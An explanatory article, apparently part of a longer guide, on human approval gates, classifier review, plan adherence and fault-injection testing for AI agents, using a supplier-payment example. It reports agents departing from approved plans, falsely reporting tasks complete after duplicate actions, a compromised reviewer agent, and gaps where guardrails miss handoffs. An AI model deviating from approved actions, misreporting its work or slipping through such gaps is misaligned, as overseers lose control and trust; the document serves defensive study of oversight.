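In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which ask about a single action, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The company takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many users approve them by reflex.

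The contrast shows that users don't approve everything. But the two kinds of request differ in content and risk, so the contrast doesn't show that users approve commands carelessly. Most commands are routine. If 50 of 10,000 commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%, so a 97% approval rate is compatible with careful review.

Users may also reject a harmless plan because they want the work done another way. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that planning together with the agent was one of four ways the developers oversaw it. Some of the 39% is probably this kind of steering. Plans also give users more to judge than most approval prompts in current products, which show one line of raw command text, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*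 (2026).

Users' settings are better evidence that they are tired of the prompts. Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Measuring how well people review commands requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

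The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught six, about 5%. If every command had needed approval from both, 110 would still have got through.

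The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, though testers who got through that many prompts may have been approving quickly from the start. Fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, since testers missed more than four in five even early in a session.

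Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers weren't working in their own codebases and had nothing to lose if a command ran. A developer with real files, or a bookkeeper with the firm's money, would presumably take more care. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and a wrong account number is much harder to spot than a command that wipes a disk. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in the study, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

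### Flagged sessions from real work

For a second comparison, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The account holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

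Harmful actions of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

These users had something at stake, so one objection to the tester study doesn't apply to them. But nobody assigned them to a mode at random, so people who approve by hand may do different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions are more often flagged for something harmless, such as an action the classifier blocked, a smaller share of their flagged sessions will involve serious harm for that reason alone. The grading model also had to judge what the user had asked for, which is the judgement that auto mode's own classifier most often gets wrong.

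### Independent studies of approval

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of these. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those goals. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on actions that a model referred to them. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

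| | Every action | Model refers some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Excessive actions blocked overall | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The first group stopped a far larger share than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They saw only 18 requests, written in plain language, and more than a third were excessive, so they had good reason to stay alert. They also distinguished between actions. While 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Again, no real money or messages were involved.

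People who received fewer requests were not stricter. The model in the second group referred all seven excessive actions, and people approved nearly half of them. A gate that blocked everything the model referred would have stopped all seven, but also three required actions. In the third group, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved most of what they were asked about. That group's approval rate is less comparable with the others because people's own rules determined which requests they received, and Yan recruited some of them later.

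People may not notice that they have stopped checking. In Salerno, Gao and colleagues' *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully. A third said they skim them, and a third said they had become less careful over time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues observed 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. People readily found defects that caused a visible failure, but they often missed the others and remained highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. A transfer to the wrong account also causes no visible failure, because the bank confirms it like any other payment.

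### People reviewing and editing plans

The 39% rejection rate might suggest that people should review plans instead of actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of review with 248 people and six simulated tasks, including a currency exchange and a credit card payment. The agent's plans for three of the tasks were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan before it ran, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

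Among the participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan. According to He and colleagues, the plans' clear structure may have made them look right. One participant admitted mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine".

Editing helped with one flawed plan. The currency task needed two transactions, but the plan put both in one step, and the agent carried out only one. Nobody got a correct result without editing, compared with 10% to 13% with it. But editing also made good plans worse. On a simple alarm task whose plan was already correct, editing lowered the share of correct results from 89–95% to 75–82%.

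Reviewing individual actions helped with a different kind of error. In a travel task, the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an unsuitable itinerary while carrying it out. Among participants who couldn't edit the plan, approving each action raised correct results from 6% to 23%. Averaged over all six tasks, neither editing the plan nor approving actions reliably improved results, and both increased participants' mental effort.

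Of 717 runs with a fully correct plan, 235 still ended in a wrong result, and about half of those had a wrong argument. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so a current model would make fewer such mistakes, but they would still matter because someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in an argument (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026).

Some evidence supports plan review. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people were not correspondingly better at correcting the problematic actions they could see. For payments, it seems sensible to let the user shape the plan and still require approval for the final transfer.

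### How to ask

A person should receive only the few proposals that rules and models can't settle, or where a mistake would be very serious. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and concludes that too many requests can reduce safety. This result is theoretical, but it agrees with the decline in Anthropic's testers. An attacker could exploit this effect by flooding the reviewer with requests. Frequent requests are also unpopular. In a survey of 21 engineers by Shukla, Feng and colleagues (*Hedwig*, 2026), 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

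Hedwig, a coding agent built by Salerno and colleagues, uses the user's earlier decisions to learn when to ask for approval, so several approvals in one part of a project make later requests there less likely. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue. A run of approved payments to Harbour Print shouldn't exempt the next payment from approval, particularly if the account number has changed.

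The request should show the exact action, the target, the amount, the source of each argument and any effects that cannot be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command without its effects. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that script. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

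The most important information should come first, and software should supply it rather than the planner, because a planner can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the programs that run agents, recommends putting the program's reason for requesting approval above anything the agent wrote, and making hidden characters visible because they can disguise a command.

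The request has to go to someone who knows enough to judge it. A developer may be able to judge a raw command, which a bookkeeper usually can't, but doesn't know whether the firm still owes Harbour Print money. One option in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* is to let people refuse a request from a locked phone but not approve it, so that nobody approves a risky action with one tap.

The reviewer should be able to edit the proposal or refuse it with a reason. A bare "no" doesn't tell the planner what was wrong, and it may propose the same payment in two parts. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. For example, "not this invoice" still allows other payments to Harbour Print, whereas "never take account numbers from email" rules out a method. People also introduce errors when they edit, as He and colleagues' alarm task shows,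 so an edited proposal should go through the fixed rules again.

Requests should expire, and silence should count as a refusal. Four of the five programs tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* wait indefinitely for an answer. By the time somebody answers, someone may have paid the invoice another way. If the user stops the task, the program should withdraw any open requests so that a late click can't restart a payment. The program must also ask before it acts, because asking after an irreversible step only notifies the person.

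### Two requests for the same payment

Suppose the planner proposes to pay the 4,200 euros to the account ending in 7731, which came from an email. The supplier record has an account ending in 3056, and the gate sends the mismatch to the bookkeeper. Here is a poor request:

> The Harbour Print payment is ready to go. It has been approved by the user and is within the limit. Allow? [Yes] [Always] [No]

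The message doesn't give the amount or the account, and it presents the planner's opinion as fact. Clicking "Always" could also permit every later payment. A busy bookkeeper who knows the firm uses Harbour Print would probably click "Yes".

A better request looks like this:

| Part | What the bookkeeper sees |
|---|---|
| Why you are being asked | This account does not match the supplier record. On record: ending 3056. Proposed: ending 7731. |
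| Action | One bank transfer of 4,200 euros to Harbour Print, account ending 7731 |
| Source of the amount | Invoice HP-2041, marked unpaid in the accounts |
| Source of the account | Email of 9 March; nobody has confirmed the sender |
| User's words | "pay Harbour Print's overdue invoices, up to 5,000 euros in total" |
| Paid so far under this request | 0 euros |
| Cannot be undone | The bank may be unable to recover the money |
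| Please check | Has the firm already paid this invoice, for example by card? |
| Answers | Pay the account on record instead; hold while I phone Harbour Print; refuse (already paid, not owed, other reason) |
| Expires | Today at 17:00; no payment without an answer |

Software fills in every row, and in practice it would show the full account numbers. A person may be the only one who knows the answer to the question about the card payment.

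The bookkeeper can't approve the transfer to 7731 directly. If Harbour Print confirms the change by phone, somebody updates the supplier record, and the planner then makes a new proposal. Nobody has tested this request. The studies above suggest it would do better than the first one, but they don't show by how much.

### Reviewing high-stakes changes by hand

Anthropic presents evidence for auto mode but still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems an organisation runs on. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with a study in which people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands.

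The advice makes more sense if the person checks what the classifier has already passed. Auto mode missed 11% of the commands in the tester study, and a single miss on a production system can be very expensive. Suppose, as in the earlier payment example, that 2% of proposals are wrong, a review costs two euros of the bookkeeper's time, and the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of good payments at a cost of 10 euros each. If the classifier misses 11% of the wrong proposals and the person catches 5% of those, a manual review pays for itself only when a mistake would cost more than about 21,500 euros. The 5% comes from only six commands, so this threshold is very rough, but it suggests saving manual review for the largest risks.

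Turning auto mode off to follow the advice would replace the classifier with a person, which the tester study suggests is a mistake. Keeping both is safer. The advice also seems to depend on someone reviewing one important change doing better than a tester clicking through prompts. That is plausible, but Anthropic's study didn't measure it. If a reviewer caught half of the classifier's misses at the same cost, the threshold would fall to about 2,200 euros, and the Harbour Print payment would be worth having a person review.

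## Making sure that what runs is what was approved

Suppose that at ten in the morning the bookkeeper approves a transfer of 4,200 euros to Harbour Print's account ending in 3056, and at noon the executor makes a transfer. The approval protects the firm only if the noon transfer is the one the bookkeeper approved and the facts the bookkeeper relied on are still true. In those two hours, the executor may depart from the plan, or somebody may edit the supplier record. The executor may also pay twice if the bank's reply gets lost.

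### Whether agents follow the plans they declare

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared three ways of running an agent:

- Flat ReAct: the agent picks one action at a time and declares no plan.
- Plan+ReAct: the model writes a plan, and the same step-by-step executor receives it as text. Nothing makes the executor follow it.
- Planning-as-Routing: the model chooses one of four kinds of plan, and a program sends the task to an executor whose code enforces that kind of plan. The four kinds are a fixed list, a list that the agent revises after each step, a tree of subgoals, and a set of competing plans that the system tries separately before keeping the best result.

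A rule-based program measured departures under Plan+ReAct by matching the declared steps with the actions in the log. A run counted as following its plan if every step that the program could score appeared in the declared order. Extra actions between the steps didn't count as departures.

| Runs that kept the plan | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
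| Mind2Web (website tasks) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (website tasks) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1%. Its text gives higher figures for WebArena than its table does. Agents kept longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

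These percentages are rough, because it is often unclear whether a run followed its plan. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed with each other only modestly (a kappa of 0.35), and the program agreed with each of them about as well (0.31 and 0.34). Some departures are sensible, such as skipping a search for an object the agent has already found. But the measure is too lenient for checking an approval, because an agent that changed Harbour Print's bank details between two approved steps would still count as having followed its plan.

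Oota and colleagues didn't score the routed runs this way, because those executors' code fixes the order of the steps, but they did measure task success. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's success rose from 48.0% with Plan+ReAct to 91.8% when every task used competing plans. That executor tried about three plans per task, but the extra attempts don't explain the whole gain, since competing plans still beat three independent ReAct runs by 12 to 38 points, depending on the model. When DeepSeek chose the kind of plan itself, its success on ALFWorld was 72.1%. On WebArena, letting it choose brought no improvement (46.0%, compared with 47.2%).

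Giving the executor an approved payment plan as text doesn't ensure that it follows the plan, so a program should hand out the approved steps and refuse any others. The executor could still make the approved transfer with the wrong account number, so the approval has to cover the arguments too.

### When the facts change after the check

A time-of-check to time-of-use error happens when a system checks something, the facts change, and the system then acts as if they hadn't. Suppose somebody changes the account in Harbour Print's supplier record from 3056 to 7731 at eleven o'clock, after the bookkeeper has approved the proposal. If the proposal is worded "pay the account on record", the executor looks up the account at noon and pays 7731, which the bookkeeper never saw.

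If the proposal contains the full account number, the money goes to 3056. That is the correct account if the edit was fraudulent, but not if Harbour Print really has changed banks. Either way, the bookkeeper would want to know about the edit before the payment.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made the first dedicated study of these errors in language-model agents. They took 66 AgentDojo tasks that needed at least two tool calls and found that 56 had a possible gap, in which one call read something and a later call assumed it hadn't changed. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o:

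- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25% of the gaps in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Combining two calls into a single tool cut the average time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to think in between.

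Together, the defences reduced the share of runs containing a gap from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The shorter gap seems more useful, though it can't help when a person takes two hours to approve a payment. Web pages have the same problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that a page can keep changing while the model decides what to click, and proposes checking the page again just before acting. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have found this weakness in ten open-source browser agents.

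#### Which changes should stop an action

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested what a last-moment check should compare. The tests used 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, on a real database. In the main test, a second program changed the data just before the write. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless.

A separate check followed by a write led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same as with no check, because the change came after the check. The researchers forced that timing, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. Three checks that the database made as part of the write allowed no unsafe writes under the conditions they covered, but they stopped different amounts of harmless work.

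| Condition for the write | Harmless changes that blocked it | Trials that ended safely with the work done |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| This record's version number hasn't changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

A version number goes up whenever somebody edits a record, so correcting Harbour Print's postal address would stop a payment to it, just as changing its bank account would. Checking the facts instead avoids this, but somebody has to list the right ones. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their list didn't cover, all five got through the check.

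The version number also has to come from software. When the check used the version number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had been shown, and sometimes that number happened to match the record's version after the harmful change. When the software recorded the version itself, there were no unsafe writes.

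### Binding the approval to one exact action

A program outside the agents can tie the bookkeeper's approval to a single transfer as follows:

1. Fix the proposal in one exact form, with every argument written out and a set order for the fields.
2. Compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes.
3. Show the approver that same proposal, and store the hash with the approver's name and decision where no agent can edit it.
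4. Record the versions of the policy, the supplier record and the invoice that the check relied on, along with an expiry time.
5. Immediately before execution, put the actual tool call into the same form, recompute the hash, and compare it with the stored one. Check the versions and the expiry time too.
6. If anything differs or the approval has expired, don't run the action. Send the proposal back for a new check.

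The exact form matters because "4200" and "4,200.00" are the same amount but have different hashes. Without a fixed format, the program would reject approved payments that were written differently.

The hash and the recorded versions catch different problems.

| After the approval | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The executor changes the amount to 2,400 euros | The hash |
| Somebody changes Harbour Print's account to 7731 | The supplier record's version |
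| The firm lowers its spending limit | The policy's version |
| The transfer waits in a queue until the next day | The expiry time |
| Somebody pays the invoice by card and doesn't record it | Nothing |

In the second case, the proposal still lists 3056, so its hash matches. *Approved Too Late* (2026) likewise distinguishes whether an action was acceptable when it was checked from whether that approval is still valid when the action runs.

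The fixed rules can resolve some mismatches without another decision from the bookkeeper. If only the postal address has changed, they can confirm that the account is the same and let the payment continue. If the account number is new, the payment should go back to a person.

*Guarded Commits* (2026) describes a similar design that ties a person's decision to the evidence they reviewed, the policy version and the path the work took to reach the action. It points out that GitHub, a service for sharing code, can tie an approval to a particular code change but not to the evidence or the policy version. The evidence matters because the hash shows only that the proposal is unchanged. If the bookkeeper saw only the planner's optimistic summary, a matching hash reveals little about what they meant to approve.

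*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) uses a signed certificate instead of a stored hash. Before acting, it compares the system's current state with the evidence behind the certificate. The single-use tokens described earlier could carry the hash in the same way.

Some gap remains between step 5 and the transfer. A database can check a condition and make a change in one operation, but the firm's supplier record and the bank's ledger are in separate systems. To prevent edits during the gap, the firm can lock the supplier record until the bank replies.

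CAPER, the sandbox system in *Shall We Approve?*, avoids this gap for shell commands by keeping the result of the trial run, so nothing has to run again after approval.

### When a transfer times out

Suppose the executor sends the approved transfer and gets no reply. The bank may never have received the request, it may have made the transfer but its reply was lost, or the request may still be on its way. The executor sees the same timeout in all three cases. If it sends the request again and both go through, Harbour Print receives 8,400 euros instead of 4,200.

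Checking the hash won't prevent a duplicate transfer, since both transfers match the approval exactly. Looking at the bank's transaction list before retrying helps only if the first transfer already appears there.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how agents deal with such faults. The tests covered 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services, including billing, mail and software deployment. A program compared each run with a complete record of what the services had done. These are the shares of runs in which the strongest models, with instructions to do everything exactly once, duplicated an action:

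| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action ran, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

Strong models usually checked whether the action had already gone through before retrying, which solved the lost-reply problem. Weaker models caused duplicates in 18% of those runs. In the other two cases, checking first couldn't reliably help. Li injected these faults deliberately, so the rates don't measure how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary work.

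#### Why checking first isn't enough

Li also proves that checking alone, however careful, cannot solve the problem of delayed requests. In the proof, the request times out at time t₀. Either the bank never received it, or the bank will make the transfer at t₀ + δ. The bank's transaction list lags by λ.

An executor that always completes the task within time T in the first case must resend the request by t₀ + T. If δ is greater than T + λ, everything the executor can look up until then is the same in both cases, so it also resends the request in the second case and the bank pays twice.

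If the bank guarantees that it will process or drop a request within some time Δ, the executor can wait for Δ + λ and then check whether the request went through. Few services document such a limit, according to Li. In tests with delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour per run worked less well than giving each request a number.

#### A stable request number

The better solution is an idempotency key, a request number that stays the same on every attempt. If the bank recognises the number, it returns the result of the first transfer instead of making another. When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, agents supplied one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case of duplication, the agent had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it when retrying. When software attached the keys instead,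 99% of runs completed the task with no duplicates.

The way the software makes the number matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it as

k = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time period)

With this formula, a retry gets a new number if it falls in the next time period or comes from a different executor, and the bank would treat it as a new payment. Harbour Print would be safer creating the number once, when the bookkeeper approves the transfer, and storing it with the approval.

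If the bank doesn't accept request numbers, the executor should check the transaction list and, if the outcome is still unclear, ask a person instead of trying again. Ordinary network software can undermine this by retrying automatically without notifying the agent. In Li's tests, such retries lowered the share of runs that finished without a duplicate from 72% to 50%.

The firm should also compare its accounts with the bank statement, because agents rarely detect their own duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete.

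### Plans that stop halfway

Suppose the approved plan is to mark the invoice "payment in progress", make the transfer, mark the invoice "paid" and email Harbour Print. A crash can leave any of these steps undone. In Oota and colleagues' household tests, which limited the number of actions, agents working through a tree of subgoals finished the whole plan on only 30% to 41% of tasks.

The right response depends on how far the plan got.

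| Last completed step | What to do next |
|---|---|
| Invoice marked "payment in progress" | Find out whether the bank made the transfer; if it definitely didn't, mark the invoice "unpaid" again |
| Transfer made | Mark the invoice "paid" |
| Invoice marked "paid" | Send the email |

Starting again from the beginning would risk repeating a payment. If the plan had left the invoice "unpaid" until the end, then after a crash following the transfer, the rule that reads the invoice's status would approve a second payment. The "payment in progress" mark prevents that. If only part of a batch of payments has gone through, the executor should send only the missing ones.

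Sometimes the firm needs a compensating action, a new action that counteracts an earlier one, such as a refund for a payment made twice. Compensation doesn't erase the earlier action, so Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. It can also fail, for instance if Harbour Print refuses to return the extra 4,200 euros.

A compensating action can also do harm, so it should go through the same gate as any other action. For example, a planner that improvises a refund could send money to another wrong account. The approver can agree to specific compensating actions along with the plan, but the exact arguments of each one still need to be checked when it runs.

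Some actions have no real compensation. The firm can send a correction after a mistaken email, but it can't make the recipient forget the first message. It makes sense to leave such actions until all the checks and reversible steps are finished. Then, if the transfer fails, the firm won't already have told Harbour Print that the money is coming.

### How two agent frameworks pause and resume

Developers often build approval steps with an existing framework. LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK can both pause a run, save its state and continue after a person answers, but they resume differently.

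#### LangGraph

A LangGraph program consists of nodes, each a piece of code that does part of the job. According to LangChain's official guide, *Interrupts*, a developer calls `interrupt()` wherever the program should pause. LangGraph then saves the program's state and waits indefinitely. To continue, the application supplies a person's answer and the identifier of the saved run.

The node then starts again from its first line, so any code before the pause runs twice. If a node creates a payment record and then asks for approval, it creates a second record when it resumes. If the pause happened in a graph nested inside another, the outer node that called the nested graph also starts again. LangChain advises developers to put actions with outside effects after the pause or in a separate node, and to make sure that anything before the pause can safely run twice.

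Another risk arises when one node contains several questions, because LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. Suppose a bookkeeper is reviewing a list of payments one at a time in such a node, and somebody inserts a payment to Harbour Paint at the top during the pause. The bookkeeper's "yes" for Harbour Print could then count as approval for Harbour Paint. Tying each answer to the hash of its proposal would prevent this.

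The person's answer can also change the action. In one of the guide's examples, it can replace an email's recipient, subject and text before the tool sends the email. An application that allows such edits to payments should compute a new hash of the edited payment and run the rules on it again.

#### OpenAI's Agents SDK

In the Agents SDK, a developer marks a tool as needing approval. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the run pauses before the tool executes and returns a list of pending requests. The application approves or rejects them and passes the saved state back. The run then resumes where it stopped, even if the request came from an agent inside another agent. If a person has answered only some requests, the run can carry out those decisions and pause again for the rest.

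An application can also approve a tool for the rest of the run, which carries the same risk as clicking "Always" on a payment request. This approval stays in effect after the run is saved and reloaded. The program's code may also change during a long pause. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved state and keeping the old version of the SDK available to finish the run.

Neither guide describes checking on resumption whether the firm's records have changed since the person approved the action. The developer has to add that check, along with the expiry time.

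#### Handoffs that the built-in checks miss

The Agents SDK also has automatic checks called guardrails, but their coverage has gaps. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the last. In a chain of researcher, planner and executor, neither would check the researcher's report to the planner or the planner's message to the executor. The output guardrail would check the executor's final answer, but only after the executor had moved the money.

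Tool guardrails check individual calls, but only calls to function tools, which developers define in their own code. OpenAI's *Guardrails* states that they don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts or the SDK's built-in tools for running commands, editing files and operating a computer. They also don't apply to the call that hands work from one agent to another, although OpenAI notes that this call looks like an ordinary tool to the model.

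Even the first agent may run a tool before the guardrail has finished checking its input, because input guardrails run at the same time as the agent by default. Developers can make the agent wait for the check to finish.

Approval requests cover more, since a tool that needs approval pauses the run even after a handoff. In LangGraph, developers have to add any approval step for a handoff themselves, but they can put the pause inside the tool so that it applies whichever agent calls it. OpenAI also advises putting checks next to the tool that causes the outside effect. For Harbour Print, that means checking the hash, the versions and the request number in the program that holds the bank credential.

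## Testing the checks and reading the results

A firm needs to know whether these gates work before it trusts them with money. Waiting for real mistakes would be slow and expensive, so testers insert mistakes on purpose, which is called fault injection. Because they know what they changed, they can follow each fault through the chain and record which gate stops it.

### Inserting faults at each handoff

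For Harbour Print, four kinds of fault cover most of what the earlier traces turned up.

| Fault | Handoff | Change to the message |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped limit | Planner to executor | Remove "up to 5,000 euros in total" |
| Swapped account | Planner to executor | Replace Harbour Print's account with Harbour Paint's |
| False finding | Researcher to planner | Report an invoice as unpaid when the firm has paid it by card |
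| Unauthorised instruction | Researcher to planner | Add a request to replace the supplier's bank details |

The tests use a copy of the firm's records and a simulated bank:

1. Run each task without a fault and save every message.
2. Run it again, with software that changes one message after the sender writes it and before the receiver reads it.
3. Confirm that the changed message arrived.
4. Record every gate's decision, including the gates after the one that stopped the action.
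5. Judge the outcome from the simulated bank and the records, because the agents' own reports may be wrong.
6. Run harmless tasks through the same gates. Some should resemble the faults, such as a real change of account that Harbour Print has confirmed by phone.

A swapped account can also start in the researcher's report, so testers should repeat each fault at every handoff where it could occur.

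Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, used a similar procedure on 100 web, programming and office tasks. They introduced faults into requests for work, tool results, and evidence sent to the agent that checks or decides. In their main experiment, 318 of 16,200 planned faults never reached their target because the run had already ended. Zhou and colleagues excluded these faults. Counting them as caught would have made the system look safer than it was.

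The same fault did much more damage at some handoffs than at others. On website administration tasks that had succeeded without a fault, a simple chain of agents running on DeepSeek still succeeded 90.7% of the time after losing a request and 72.2% after losing a tool result, but never after losing the final evidence. Agents could often fetch a lost tool result again, but by the last handoff they had finished using the tools.

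Failures from incomplete messages were the hardest to notice. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% showed no immediate sign of a problem. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and zero when the whole evidence message was missing. Some of these failures had the right answer but lacked the required evidence. Still, dropped limits deserve more tests than lost messages, because an executor can pay after receiving a message without the limit but not if it receives no message.

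*AgentCheck* (2026), a test tool that alters what an agent's tools return, gave a similar result. Agents averaged 4.2 to 5.2 out of 10 on data-quality faults and at least 7.8 on failed tool calls and security faults.

A fault must also be able to do harm. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) requires that a misdirected tool call reach a tool that behaves differently than the intended one. Similarly, removing the 5,000-euro limit tests nothing unless the overdue invoices total more than 5,000 euros.

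That paper's software logs each fault in a separate record, while the tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks faults on the ordinary trace. This is convenient for the tester, but the agents and gates must not be able to read the marks.

#### What counts as a catch

A warning is useful only if it leads to a response. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the wrong information.

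These figures probably make agents look worse at recovering than they are, because a sample of failures leaves out runs in which a warning led to a successful repair. Another limitation is that a language model did the annotation. The distinctions are still useful for a test log, which should record whether contrary evidence was available, whether anything flagged the fault, and whether the wrong value was removed.

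The log should also distinguish actions blocked by a check from actions that failed because the system crashed. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. If a crash prevents a payment to the wrong account, the log should not count it as a success for the checks.

### Three numbers

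The results need to include at least the unsafe action rate and the judgment bypass rate, both defined earlier, and legitimate task completion, which is the share of harmless tasks that the system finished correctly.

A gate that refused every action would score perfectly if it were judged only on its unsafe action rate. Measuring task completion as well would reveal the problem, because the gate would also refuse harmless payments.

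The judgment bypass rate counts failed reviews even when a later gate stops the action, so it shows how much the result depends on the last gate. When Safin and colleagues compromised the reviewing agent, the bypass rate was 100%, although no unsafe action ran. A firm that looked only at the number of unsafe actions that ran might conclude that the reviewer worked and relax the policy check, which was all that stopped the attack.

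Safin and colleagues counted a harmless task as completed whenever the gates allowed it. In a working system, a task can fail after every gate has approved it, and a planner can sometimes recover from a false block. Testers should therefore count the tasks that actually finish, and also run the same tasks without the gates so that they don't blame the gates for the planner's failures.

### How to read a zero

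Suppose that a test has 24 different unsafe tasks and no unsafe action runs. If the true unsafe action rate is u, the chance of this result is (1 − u)²⁴. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 11.7%

So the true rate could be as high as about 12%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of tasks.

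| Different tasks, no unsafe actions | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Running the same 24 tasks with three random seeds gives 72 runs, but the repeats add less evidence than new tasks would, because a gate that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again. The upper limit would fall to 4.1% only if all 72 runs were independent tests.

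The formula given earlier for a panel of judges also works here. If the results of k runs of one task have a correlation of ρ, the runs count as about k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ) independent runs. With three runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, each task counts as 1.5 independent runs, so the 72 runs count as 36 and the upper limit is about 8%. A fixed rule that gets the same proposal each time would produce a correlation of 1, so the repeats would add nothing.

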